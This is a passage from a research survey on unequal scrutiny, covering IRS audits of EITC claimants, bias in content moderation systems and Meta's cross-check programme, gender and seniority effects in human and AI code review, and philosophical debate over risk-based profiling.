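Among EITC claimants, those with the most underreported tax often had hidden business income and were disproportionately non-Black. Black claimants' returns appeared more likely to break the rules about claiming children. The researchers' simulated system selected Black claimants more often than non-Black claimants when it was set to detect overclaimed credits, but less often when it was set to detect all underreported tax.

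The goal did not fully explain the gap in audits. Black claimants overclaimed credits at higher rates, but the difference was too small to account for the gap. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that the data available to the IRS, such as indirect evidence about who has custody of a child, may predict errors less well for some groups. They could not examine this fully because the details of the selection model are confidential.

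Under the definition used here, this case is harder to judge than a name on a bank statement. The researchers think it unlikely that the IRS treats identical returns differently by race. But whether two claimants are alike in every relevant respect depends on whether one compares their overclaimed credits or their total unpaid tax, and the IRS chose overclaimed credits. An AI agent would face the same problem if its operator told it to look for the kind of error that is easiest to prove.

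Cost is one reason for the IRS to prefer such errors. It conducts about 70% of its audits by post, which is much cheaper than sending an examiner. Auditing business income costs more per case but, in the simulations, uncovered more unpaid tax. Poorer taxpayers may struggle to understand the letter or find the documents for a postal audit. The IRS often holds back the refund during the audit and generally disallows the claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply. Its records would then show a successful check even if the claim was valid.

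The agency has since changed its methods. The IRS (2023) said in a September letter that it had adjusted how its risk scores use information about where children live, and that it was testing two other ways of selecting EITC cases. Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, announced that from October 2023 the agency would substantially reduce postal audits of people claiming refundable credits. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity (2024) noted that the IRS and the Treasury had confirmed the racial gap in their own research.

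The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), a government watchdog, then reviewed the changes. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) confirms that the number of EITC audits fell, but finds that the IRS still needed to define its process for reducing the racial disparity. Fewer audits spare many Black taxpayers the burden of being audited, but can leave the disparity unchanged. If the IRS halved its audits of every group, the ratio of Black taxpayers' audit rate to that of other taxpayers would stay the same.

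## What does content moderation show?

Commercial moderation services wrongly flag many harmless posts that mention gay, Black, Jewish or Muslim people, and miss much of the abuse that avoids obvious slurs. Most of this evidence is about classifiers, which score a text but can't investigate it. The most detailed account of how a platform divides its reviewers' effort is about Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which gave posts by politicians, celebrities and advertisers extra reviews before removing them. None of the studies below measured how much effort an AI agent spends on posts by different groups.

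### From a flag to an appeal

Moderation usually starts when software flags a post or a user reports it. The post may then join a queue. Meta, for example, aims to put the most harmful content first. A person or an AI model reviews the post, and the platform decides what to do with it. If the platform removes the post, the author may be able to appeal.

Platforms can also restrict a post without deleting it, and an audit of removals would miss these restrictions. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) lists temporary holds, age barriers and exclusion from recommendations among the alternatives to deletion.

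Suppose two groups of users, A and B, each write 10,000 posts, and 200 of each group's posts break the rules. The software flags every rule-breaking post, plus 100 harmless posts from A and 500 from B. The platform hides flagged posts until a reviewer reads them, which takes one day for A and two days for B because fewer reviewers know B's dialect. The reviewers make no mistakes. A harmless post normally gets 600 views on its first day and 200 on its second, and loses the views from any day it spends hidden.

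| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Posts flagged | 300 | 700 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 100 | 500 |
| Wait for review | 1 day | 2 days |
| Views lost by harmless posts | 60,000 | 400,000 |
| Posts removed | 200 | 200 |
| Harmless posts removed | 0 | 0 |

The removal rate is 2% for both groups, and nobody has grounds for an appeal. But group B's harmless posts lose nearly seven times as many views as group A's.

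The platform could detect the problem from its log. The software flags 7% of B's posts and 3% of A's, but only 29% of the flags on B are correct, compared with 67% on A. Under the robust outcome test described earlier, this combination of more checks and a lower hit rate is evidence of discrimination.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that users produce in a quarter. At that rate, Meta could wrongly remove up to 100 million pieces of content for every 100 billion produced. The figure doesn't show what share of removals were mistakes or whose posts Meta removed. It also covers only removals, so it leaves out harmless posts that Meta delayed and then cleared.

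Outside researchers may be able to get more detailed data under the EU's Digital Services Act. Hartmann and colleagues note that the act gives approved researchers a right to data from very large platforms for studying systemic risks, but that this right doesn't extend to separate companies that supply moderation software, such as Google's sister company Jigsaw.

### Five commercial moderation services

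Hartmann and colleagues tested five services: those from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Jigsaw's Perspective. A customer submits a text and gets back scores for categories such as hate speech. The customer chooses how high a score must be to count as a flag and what to do with flagged posts. None of the services can read the rest of a conversation or look up the author.

The researchers sent about five million queries, all in English, between March and August 2024, so current versions may perform differently. They used four collections of texts that people or software had labelled as hateful or not. Two of them show how the errors change with the kind of hate speech. HateXplain contains short posts with explicit hate, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus focuses on stereotypes and other implicit hate.

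| Service | Explicit hate: harmless posts flagged | Explicit hate: hateful posts missed | Implicit hate: harmless posts flagged | Implicit hate: hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| Google | 77% | 4% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 41% | 9% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

Every service missed more hateful posts when the hate was implicit and flagged more harmless posts in the explicit collection. These collections consist of difficult cases, so the error rates would probably be much lower for ordinary posts.

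Some errors were much more common for particular groups. In a third collection, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful. Most services often missed hate speech against disabled people.

A matched-pair test provides stronger evidence of bias because the collections may contain harder cases for some groups than for others. Hartmann and colleagues compared about 35,000 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they used a word for a marginalised group or for the corresponding dominant group. The word "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. With that increase, a harmless sentence that would have scored 0.35 scores 0.59 and is flagged if the customer's threshold is 0.5.

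Identity words generally changed scores more in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, where other words had already made the score high. The effect also varied by group and service. Words for Latino people often scored lower than words for white people, and OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

This test measures how unequally the services flag posts *about* different groups. The researchers had no information about who wrote the posts, so they couldn't test whether the services flag posts *by* members of those groups more often. That seems likely, since gay people presumably use the word "gay" more than others do.

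To find out what caused the errors, the researchers estimated how much each word contributed to a score, then read about 2,000 of the misclassified texts. Neutral sentences that mentioned a group made up 27% of the texts Microsoft wrongly flagged and 20% of Amazon's, but only 6% of Perspective's. Replies that argued against hate speech made up another 6% to 9% for each service. In some of the hateful posts that the services missed, words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" had lowered the score.

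Some of the labels were doubtful. When the researchers reread the posts, they judged that 13% of those Perspective had supposedly flagged in error were hateful, and that 7% to 12% of those each service had supposedly missed were harmless.

The same person can suffer from both kinds of error. A service may flag a gay user's post about his own life and let through a coded insult directed at him. An agent that reviewed only flagged posts could correct the first error by reading the post carefully, but it would never see the insult.

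### Reclaimed slurs

Some harmless posts contain slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves, often as a sign of friendship or pride. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied 300 posts containing one of three slurs, aimed at Black people, gay people and women, in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. They recruited 21 annotators from these communities, and six to nine of them read the posts for each slur. The annotators said whether a moderation model should report each post as hate speech, first if its author belonged to the targeted group and then if the author did not.

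The researchers compared these answers with scores from Perspective, which is a classifier and sees only the text. For $n$ posts, their measure of disagreement is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |h_i - s_i|,$$

where $h_i$ is the share of annotators who would report post $i$ and $s_i$ is Perspective's score. If one annotator in six would report a post and Perspective scores it 0.7, the disagreement on that post is about 0.53.

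| Slur aimed at | Disagreement if the author belongs to the group | Disagreement if the author does not |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Gay people | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Women | 0.18 | 0.22 |

For the anti-Black slur, Perspective's scores were much closer to what annotators wanted if the author was not Black. It scored every post containing that word at 0.40 or higher, including one that paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname. It also gave a high score to a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, because a British slang word for a cigarette is also an anti-gay slur.

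The annotators often disagreed with one another too. Their agreement on whether to report posts by members of the targeted group was between 0.17 and 0.20, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The sample was also small and unusual, since the researchers recruited through organisations for people who work in AI.

A moderator who wanted to protect reclaimed language would often need to know who wrote the post. An agent could look at the author's photograph, past posts and followers, and might then clear more harmless posts by Black users. But it would also search those users' accounts for evidence of their race, which it wouldn't do to people whose posts it could clear from the text alone. The search also might not settle the question, given how often the annotators disagreed.

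### Languages with few tools and moderators

Moderation can also be inadequate because a platform has poor software or too few staff for a language. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 experts, most of whom worked on Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua. Each of these languages has between 8 million and 100 million speakers but few good datasets for training AI models.

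Methods designed for English can fail on other languages. Many programs reduce words to their roots before analysing a text. One Tamil word for nipples, which is common in sexual harassment, becomes the root for "sprout", so the software misses it. Hateful language also changes quickly. A Swahili researcher said that people spread hatred with a word meaning "spots" during Kenya's 2007–08 election and with the title of a popular song in 2022. The researcher couldn't get the data needed to study the change.

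Several experts blamed the platforms for this lack of data. Meta, X and Reddit have restricted access to users' posts, and TikTok offers researchers access only in the US and Europe. A Quechua linguist said Google had proposed that Quechua speakers help it without pay.

The experts also described a lack of investment. One who had worked at Meta said its safety team put the US first because most of the revenue came from Western markets. Shahid and colleagues cite a 2021 report that Meta spent 87% of its misinformation budget on the US, which had about 10% of Meta's users.

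These interviews help explain why moderation might be worse in some languages, but they didn't measure error rates or reviewers' time. They also cover two separate problems, poor tools (such as software that misreads Tamil posts) and unequal scrutiny (which can result from a shortage of Tamil-speaking reviewers). Posts can be wrongly removed as well as wrongly left up. For example, platforms have removed Tamil news articles as dangerous speech.

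Meta has addressed part of the problem for Arabic. Its *Israel Palestine HRDD Implementation update 2025* (2025) describes a new system that detects a post's dialect and sends the post to the moderators most likely to understand it. But Meta decided to take no further action on a recommendation to track how common hateful conduct is against each protected group. Without those figures, it is hard to tell whether the new system reduces abuse for the groups that face the most of it.

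### Meta's cross-check programme

More scrutiny can also be a privilege. Under its cross-check programme, Meta gives certain posts extra reviews before deciding whether to remove them. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* dates the programme to 2013 and describes it as a way to prevent mistaken removals.

The Oversight Board, a body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, learned of cross-check in 2021 while considering the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts. That September, the *Wall Street Journal* published internal documents about the programme from Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee. Meta then asked the Board for advice, and much of what is known about cross-check comes from the resulting *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022.

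Meta kept a list of accounts entitled to extra review, including politicians, news organisations, celebrities and major advertisers. When software or a moderator found that a listed account had broken the rules, Meta left the post up and sent it to a regional team. If that team agreed, a more specialised team reviewed the post, and difficult cases could go on to senior executives. A post could go through up to five reviews, but if any reviewer found no violation, the process ended and the post stayed up.

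This design heavily favours the author. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a post that breaks the rules. The chance that at least one of four extra reviewers clears it is $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%.

The reviews were also slow. Meta took more than five days on average to decide about listed accounts' posts. The average was about 12 days for posts from the US and 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days. Unlike most delays, these helped the person under review, because the post stayed visible during the period when it would get most of its views. They hurt the people whom the post harmed. The footballer Neymar, for example, posted intimate images of another person without their consent, and users viewed the video 56 million times before Meta removed it. Meta removed only the content, though it told the Board that it would normally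 have disabled the account.

Ordinary users had a weaker version of this protection. From 2021, Meta used an algorithm to find posts, from any user, that moderators might have misjudged, and queued them for a second review. But its regional teams had to handle listed accounts first. If nobody reviewed an ordinary user's post within two to four days, Meta carried out the original decision.

Reviewers who did reach these posts reversed 70% to 80% of the original decisions. The Board considered it highly likely that Meta was also removing many harmless posts without a second review. The error rate among those posts may have been lower than 70%, because the algorithm prioritized decisions that seemed more likely to be mistakes. For listed accounts, the reversal rate varied from 30% to 90% over the year, so in some periods most of the guaranteed reviews went to posts that did break the rules.

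The benefits went disproportionately to North America. The US and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but accounted for 42% of the reviews of listed accounts' posts. That is about seven times as many reviews per user as in the rest of the world. The Board noted that Meta also earned the most per user in those two countries.

Meta defended the list by saying that it protected journalists in war zones and people who repeat abuse in order to condemn it. It also argued that removing a popular account's post by mistake affects many followers. These might be relevant reasons for a closer look, but Meta had no systematic way to identify the journalists and activists who needed protection, although it had a team for listing government officials. The Board concluded that business concerns had shaped the programme more than human rights had. Meta also couldn't show that cross-check decisions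 were more accurate than ordinary ones, apparently because it didn't track their accuracy.

The Board made 32 recommendations. Meta agreed to separate, where possible, accounts listed for business reasons from those listed for human rights reasons, but refused to let users apply for a place on the list. *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025) reports that in March 2025 Meta asked the Board how to extend cross-check to more users. Meta then invested further in a separate system that sends decided cases to other reviewers until a majority agrees.

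The list grew from 13,500 US accounts in 2020 to 799,000 by 2025, according to Rijo's article *Meta's cross-check list grew 59-fold...* (2026). Meta had earlier reported about 660,000 users and other entities for October 2021, but it didn't limit that figure to the US, so the counts may not be directly comparable. Rijo also reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he hadn't seen the list and wasn't sure whether the company had adopted the Board's recommendations.

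### Language models as moderators

Meta is giving language models some of its human moderators' work. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that the company had begun testing tools built on these models and would use fewer outside contractors. In a newsroom post that RTÉ quoted, Meta said that AI would take on repetitive reviews of graphic content, as well as areas such as drug sales and scams, while people would continue to review some content.

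OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated news summary, reports that Meta has already replaced about 50% of its human moderation and aims to replace more than 90% by late 2026. These figures need confirmation from a better source.

The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that Meta said it would stop scanning for "less severe policy violations" and use its automated systems to look for terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. This could reduce false flags from biased classifiers. But Meta would then rely more on user reports to find lesser violations, and a group that other users report unfairly could still face more reviews.

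*Mod-Guide*, a research tool, shows how a language model might use more context. To build it, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) worked with 22 members of Bangladesh's Hindu and Chakma minorities to collect 132 examples of insensitive speech, with explanations of why each was hurtful. The tool retrieves relevant explanations and gives them to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, which writes feedback about a post. Fifteen people from majority and minority communities rated the feedback, and their views of its usefulness differed by ethnicity but not by religion.

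This addresses a problem with the five commercial services, since the model receives information that isn't in the post. But retrieval is a fixed part of the software, so the experiment doesn't show how much context a model would look for on its own. A matched-pair test that varied the author's name could measure that by counting how often an agent reads the surrounding conversation, searches the author's history or passes the case to a person.

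## What does code review show?

In one experiment, AI reviewers approved code by women more often than code by men, although the women's code passed its tests no more often. The experiment recorded only approvals, so it can't show whether the reviewers looked less closely at the women's code. The evidence about how closely reviewers look comes from studies of human reviewers. Engineers at Google who were women, older or not white were more likely to go through unusually long reviews. Eye-tracking experiments show that a label on identical code can change where reviewers look or for how long.

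### From a proposed change to a merge

A programmer who wants to alter a shared program submits the change for review, often as a "pull request". The reviewer sees the old and new lines side by side, with a description of the change and usually the author's name. The reviewer can comment on particular lines, request revisions or approve the change. If the reviewer requests revisions, the author submits a new version for another review. After approval, someone merges the change into the program.

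Suppose two programmers submit the same 30-line fix to a login page. An AI reviewer reads the first programmer's changed lines and approves them within minutes. For the second programmer, it opens six related files, runs all the tests, writes nine comments and requests two revisions, so approval takes four days. The project merges both changes, so its list of merged changes shows no difference. An auditor would have to compare the review rounds, comments, time taken, files opened and tests run, as well as who reviewed each change.

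Some of these measures are ambiguous. A review may take four days because the reviewer was thorough or because they forgot about it, and a comment may teach the author something or just delay the work. Human reviewers also leave little record of which files they read, whereas an agent's log can list every file it read.

### Acceptance, delay and choice of reviewer

Sultana, Turzo and Bosu (2022), in *Code Reviews in Open Source Projects*, studied 1,010 projects with public code. They divided the projects into 14 datasets, ten for individual projects such as Android and four for groups of projects on GitHub. They compared men and women after adjusting for factors such as the size of the change and its author's experience.

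| | Datasets with a significant gap | Gap favours men | Gap favours women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of the author's changes | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| Time taken to review them | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| Number of other people's changes reviewed | 12 | 11 | 1 |

(The paper's abstract says that reviews were faster for women in seven datasets, but its detailed results list eight.)

The group with higher odds of acceptance sometimes had longer reviews. In Android, women's changes had slightly higher odds of acceptance than men's but took 12% longer to review. In the Go programming language project, women's changes had lower odds of acceptance but shorter reviews. An audit of acceptance alone would have misled readers about how long women waited in either project.

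The most consistent gap was that women review fewer changes than men, which doesn't measure how closely other people check women's changes. Most reviewers take part by invitation, and Sultana and colleagues suggest that men may tend to invite other men. Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues found that women at Google do about 25% fewer reviews than men, partly because code authors tended to choose men. Software that recommended reviewers amplified this bias. The choice of reviewer also affects the scrutiny a change receives, since some reviewers are stricter or busier than others.

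### Pushback at Google

The largest study of scrutiny itself is *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review* (Murphy-Hill, Jaspan and colleagues, 2022). It covers more than two million reviews of changes by over 30,000 Google engineers in the first half of 2019. "Pushback" means that a reviewer blocks a change in a way that feels like unnecessary personal conflict. Murphy-Hill and Kammer (2020), in *Predicting Developers' Negative Feelings about Code Review*, surveyed 1,317 developers about such experiences and matched their answers to review logs.

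That earlier work identified three warning signs: many rounds, a lot of reviewing time, and a lot of time the author spent responding. A typical high-pushback review was in the top tenth on all three, with more than nine rounds, 48 minutes of reviewing and 112 minutes of the author's time. The measure doesn't depend on whether the reviewer eventually approves the change.

The table shows the odds of high pushback relative to a comparison group. To give a sense of scale, the last column assumes that 10% of the comparison group's changes meet high pushback.

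| Author | Compared with | Odds ratio | Chance of high pushback if the comparison group's is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 1.21 | 12% |
| Hispanic or Latino | White | 1.15 | 11% |
| Asian | White | 1.42 | 14% |
| Black | White | 1.54 | 15% |
| Aged 60 or over | Aged 18 to 24 | Over 3 | Over 25% |

The researchers estimated that the extra rounds took engineers who were not white men about 1,050 hours a day in total. That is about 4% of the time Google's engineers spent responding to reviewers, though the researchers advise caution about the figure.

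These gaps could have causes other than bias. The researchers adjusted for factors such as the size of the change and the author's seniority, but couldn't measure code quality. They had expected Asian engineers to meet less pushback than white engineers, and they suggest that engineers who speak English as a second language may need longer to explain their code.

The adjustments could also hide some unequal scrutiny. The analysis controlled for the number of reviewers, and each additional reviewer multiplied the odds of high pushback by 2.73. If changes by Black engineers attracted more reviewers for no good reason, the analysis would leave out the resulting extra pushback. This is the included-variable bias described earlier.

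### Identical code under different labels

Experiments can rule out differences in code quality by showing everyone the same code. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, and randomly varied whether the author appeared as a junior or a very senior engineer. When the author appeared junior, reviewers rated the code 0.15 standard deviations lower and the author's competence 0.18 lower, but they wrote about the same number of comments.

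The label therefore changed reviewers' judgements but had no detectable effect on their scrutiny. Comment count is a crude measure of scrutiny, though. Some participants wrote no comments even when the code contained planted bugs, so the researchers later required at least one. The experiment also had only one round of review, and extra rounds are a large part of pushback at Google.

Butler and colleagues estimate that bias could account for roughly a third of the gap in pushback between junior and senior engineers at Google. They divided the effect on competence ratings in their experiment by the effect on pushback at Google, and they describe the result as only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It may still be too high, since the number of comments, their only measure of how people reviewed, didn't change.

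Eye tracking can detect differences in scrutiny that acceptance rates and review times miss. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) asked 37 students to review six Java bug fixes each, with labels showing the author's seniority and the fix's priority. Reviewers accepted 54% of the fixes labelled as a senior developer's work and 57% of those labelled as a junior's, and spent about seven minutes per fix in both cases. But they looked more at the most relevant blocks of code when the author was labelled as senior.

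The priority label changed the total effort reviewers put in. They spent 449 seconds on high-priority fixes and 406 on low-priority ones. Acceptance rates were 56% and 50%, which was not a significant difference. An audit that compared only acceptance rates could miss a difference in effort like this one, although urgency may be a fair reason to take more care. With only 222 reviews, the experiment could reliably detect only acceptance gaps of about 19 percentage points or more.

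Labelling code as AI-generated can also draw attention to it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, showed 32 software professionals code written by people, with some parts labelled as AI-generated. Reviewers looked at the labelled parts for longer, by up to 15 seconds (60%) for one complex 25-line section. Their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length with or without the label, which the researchers interpret as equal thoroughness.

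Participants may have looked longer at the labelled code for reasons other than suspicion. The label included the request that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they had used it in their review. Some went back and forth to check that the code did what the request asked, which they couldn't do for unlabelled code.

### A proposal to detect bias from eye movements

In *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review*, Alebachew and Brown (2024) propose software that would detect possible bias during a review. They plan to show reviewers code with randomly assigned labels for the author's group, and to record their eye movements, typing and cursor movements. They would then train several kinds of model to recognise patterns that accompany biased decisions.

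The paper is only a plan, with no data and no working detector. It describes an earlier attempt by other researchers to detect bias from eye movements and bodily signals while people read statements that agreed or conflicted with their opinions. The best program was right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the more common answer.

The detector would also need examples of biased reviews to learn from, which are hard to identify. If a reviewer rejects a change labelled as a woman's, nobody knows whether that reviewer would have accepted it under a man's name. Randomly assigning the names can reveal an average bias across many reviews, but not which individual reviews were biased. A detector that used an AI reviewer's log would have the same problem, except that an auditor can rerun the AI on the same code with a different name.

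### AI reviewers and the author's gender

Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review*, asked 59 people with programming experience to complete short tasks with the help of a language model, such as writing a function that checks passwords or repairing one that counts valid hashtags. Eleven models then reviewed each of the 97 usable submissions, 39 by women and 58 by men. The models approved women's code in 70.6% of reviews and men's in 62.9%.

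| Reviewing models | Women's code approved | Men's code approved | Gap in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 84.6% | 81.9% | 2.7 | 0.76 |
| OpenAI | 76.9% | 72.8% | 4.1 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek | 65.0% | 54.6% | 10.4 | 0.10 |
| Llama, run by the company Groq | 52.6% | 36.2% | 16.4 | 0.04 |

Women's code was not more correct. It passed its tests 38.5% of the time, compared with 43.1% for men's, a difference that could easily be chance. Automated scores for style, complexity and ease of maintenance didn't differ significantly either. All the reviewing models date from 2025 or earlier.

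The result is weaker evidence of gender bias than it first appears, because the models were given the code without its author's name. They must have responded to something in the code itself. They were supposed to approve code that was "correct, readable, and maintainable", and women's code scored slightly better on average for style and maintainability, which might explain part of the gap. A matched-pair test would avoid this problem.

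The overall gap is also less certain than its p-value of about 0.008 implies. That value seems to be calculated as if all 1,067 reviews were independent, but they come from 11 models reviewing the same 97 submissions. If the models always agreed, there would be only 97 independent results, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 43% of the time. The models sometimes disagreed, so the right p-value is somewhere between 0.008 and 0.43. The Llama result would also no longer be significant after a standard correction for testing four groups of models.

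In another experiment, Janzen and colleagues had models write code in response to requests worded in stereotypically masculine or feminine ways. A reviewing model told to act as "Jack", a senior engineer, approved code from the feminine requests slightly more often (p = 0.049). But the feminine requests also asked for brief comments in the code, while the masculine ones asked for code only.

*Style, Not Self* (2026) reports that when Claude compared solutions by two other models, and only one included a written description of what the code does, Claude chose the solution with the description 76% of the time.

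### A closer look or a different standard

Janzen and colleagues did not measure comments or depth of review. Each model had to approve the code or request changes with a single word or label, and had no other files to open or tests to run. A higher approval rate for women's code could mean that the models examined it less thoroughly or judged it more generously.

An auditor who knows which code works can begin to separate these explanations. A reviewer who looks more closely should approve more of the working code and reject more of the faulty code, while one who applies a stricter standard will reject more of both.

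Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, provide data for such a comparison. They asked models to judge working and faulty solutions to programming problems, then added a comment suggesting that the author was a beginner, such as "I'm new to coding". Averaging GPT-4o's results for C++, Python, Java and JavaScript gives:

| | No comment | Beginner's comment |
|---|---|---|
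| Working code that GPT-4o judged correct | 86.2% | 80.7% |
| Faulty code that GPT-4o judged incorrect | 60.4% | 66.4% |
| All verdicts that were right | 73.3% | 73.5% |

GPT-4o caught more of the supposed beginners' mistakes but also rejected more of their working code, and its overall accuracy hardly changed. It seems to have applied a stricter standard to their code rather than examined it more closely. Comments suggesting that the author was an expert had a smaller effect. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, also found that cues of authority could change which of two pieces of code an AI judge preferred. Both experiments measured verdicts, so neither shows directly whether AI reviewers make fewer checks on code by senior or trusted authors.

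Janzen and colleagues know which submissions passed their tests, so they could make the same comparison, but they report approval rates only for working and faulty code combined.

A one-word verdict can also hide a preference that is too weak to change it. In *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025), language models reviewed scientific papers while the researchers varied details about the authors. The models favoured authors from highly ranked institutions, and hidden biases were more pronounced in the probabilities behind the ratings. Before a model prints a rating, it assigns a probability $P(k)$ to each possible score $k$. The average of the scores, weighted by these probabilities, is

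$$\bar{r} = \sum_k k\,P(k).$$

Suppose a model gives a paper a 90% chance of scoring 6 and a 10% chance of scoring 7 under one author's name, but a 60% chance of a 6 and a 40% chance of a 7 under another's. If the model always outputs the most likely score, the paper gets a 6 both times, even though the probability-weighted averages are 6.1 and 6.4. In code review, an auditor could similarly compare the probability that a model approves the same code under different names. This would reveal a hidden bias in the verdict, but not whether the model had checked one author's code less.

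### The cost of a lighter review

Easy approval isn't necessarily a benefit. In the experiment by Janzen and colleagues, models approved 70.6% of women's code, although only 38.5% of it passed its tests. So at least 32 of every 100 reviews of women's code approved code that failed, compared with at least about 20 of every 100 for men's code. The reviewers didn't see the original tasks, so they couldn't know everything the code was meant to do, but a project that merged this code would still have the bugs.

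Suppose two groups of programmers each submit 1,000 changes, and 50 changes in each group contain a security flaw. An AI reviewer runs the tests on group A's changes and catches 40 of the flaws, but only skims group B's changes and catches 20. Users are then exposed to 10 flaws from A and 30 from B.

The project's records will later show three times as many security flaws from authors in group B as from those in group A, although both groups wrote equally good code. A manager who relied on these records might give group B's authors work with less responsibility. They would also have missed comments that could have taught them to avoid the flaws.

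### Who checks code written by AI?

AI-written code can get more or less scrutiny than human-written code, depending on the measure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds when the code came from AI. It also cites a finding that many AI-written pull requests get no review at all. An average number of rounds calculated only from reviewed code would leave out those pull requests.

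AI also does much of the remaining checking. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 39,122 review comments on AI-written pull requests in popular projects and found that agents wrote 72% of them. Some of the human comments instructed an agent instead of assessing the code. People may also read a change without commenting, so these records can understate human scrutiny.

AI reviewers may be too generous to their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rated their own code changes as more correct than identical changes attributed to other models. These ratings don't show whether the models checked their own code less. An experiment could test this by letting the models open files and run tests, then counting how often they did each.

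## When is unequal scrutiny justified?

An insurer can usually justify checking one claim more closely than another if something in the claim makes fraud more likely. A closer check based on the claimant's group is much harder to justify, even if fraud is more common in that group. US, UK and EU law all restrict such checks, and in some cases an extra request for documents is enough to break the law. Giving every claim the same quick check can also be unfair, because it is less accurate for people with sparse records.

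Much of the disagreement is about the word "relevant" in the definition of unequal scrutiny. If a group's higher fraud rate is a relevant fact about each of its members, two claims that differ only in the claimant's group are not alike, and checking one more than the other is not unequal scrutiny.

### The case for checking by risk

Suppose groups A and B each file 2,000 claims, and the insurer can use the facts of each claim to sort it into one of three risk levels.

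| | Chance of fraud | Claims from A | Claims from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 80% | 40 | 80 |
| Medium risk | 10% | 360 | 960 |
| Low risk | 0% | 1,600 | 960 |
| Expected frauds | | 68 | 160 |

The best argument for checking the riskiest claims first is that it catches more fraud and puts fewer honest people through a check. With 300 checks, the insurer finds 114 frauds and checks 186 honest people this way, compared with about 17 frauds and 283 honest people if it picks claims at random.

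The argument is much weaker when group membership is the only thing the insurer knows. Fraud is more than twice as common in B (8%, against 3.4% in A), so the insurer might make all 300 random checks there. It would find 24 frauds instead of 17, and all 276 honest people it checked would belong to B. In this example, knowing the group helps the insurer find only 7 extra frauds, compared with about 97 from knowing the facts of the claims.

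Mathias Risse and Richard Zeckhauser argue in *Racial Profiling* (2004) that police may sometimes use race as one indicator among several if doing so prevents more crime. They accept that profiling hurts innocent people, but attribute most of the harm to racism in the wider society, which would remain if profiling stopped. In *Racial Profiling versus Community* (2006), Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen objects that the majority can't treat a minority's higher crime rate as a fixed fact if the majority helps sustain the conditions behind it.

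Regulators sometimes ask for risk-based scrutiny. Multerer and colleagues point out that guidance on money laundering encourages banks to consider a customer's country, residency status and account age. The same banks also face growing pressure to show that their models don't rely on protected characteristics without good reason.

### Three replies

The risk estimates may be wrong. They usually come from past checks, so a feedback loop can distort them. If the insurer's 10% figure for medium-risk claims were really 5% for B and 20% for A, an insurer following the table above would direct many checks to the wrong people. Random checks would reveal the error.

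Even when risk estimates are accurate, using them to decide whom to check places a burden on innocent people that they can't avoid. An honest claimant can keep receipts and answer letters promptly, but can't change how often other members of the group commit fraud. Defenders of profiling can reply that every method of selection burdens some innocent people, and that checking by risk burdens fewer of them in total. That reply is good when the burden is small and spread over many people, but less convincing when the same people are checked at the bank, the benefits office and the airport, because each operator counts only its own checks.

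Suspicion may also wrong a person without causing any further harm, a view Rima Basu defends in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019). One of her examples is the Black historian John Hope Franklin, who hosted a dinner at his Washington club in 1995. A woman there took him for an attendant and asked him to fetch her coat. Most of the Black people in the club may well have been staff, so she may have had statistical evidence for her belief. Basu argues that she still wronged Franklin by believing this about him.

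In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018), Georgi Gardiner argues that this kind of moral limit on belief is unnecessary, because beliefs like the woman's usually fail ordinary standards of evidence. Statistics about a club's staff support the belief that a given Black man there is *probably* an attendant, but not the belief that he is one.

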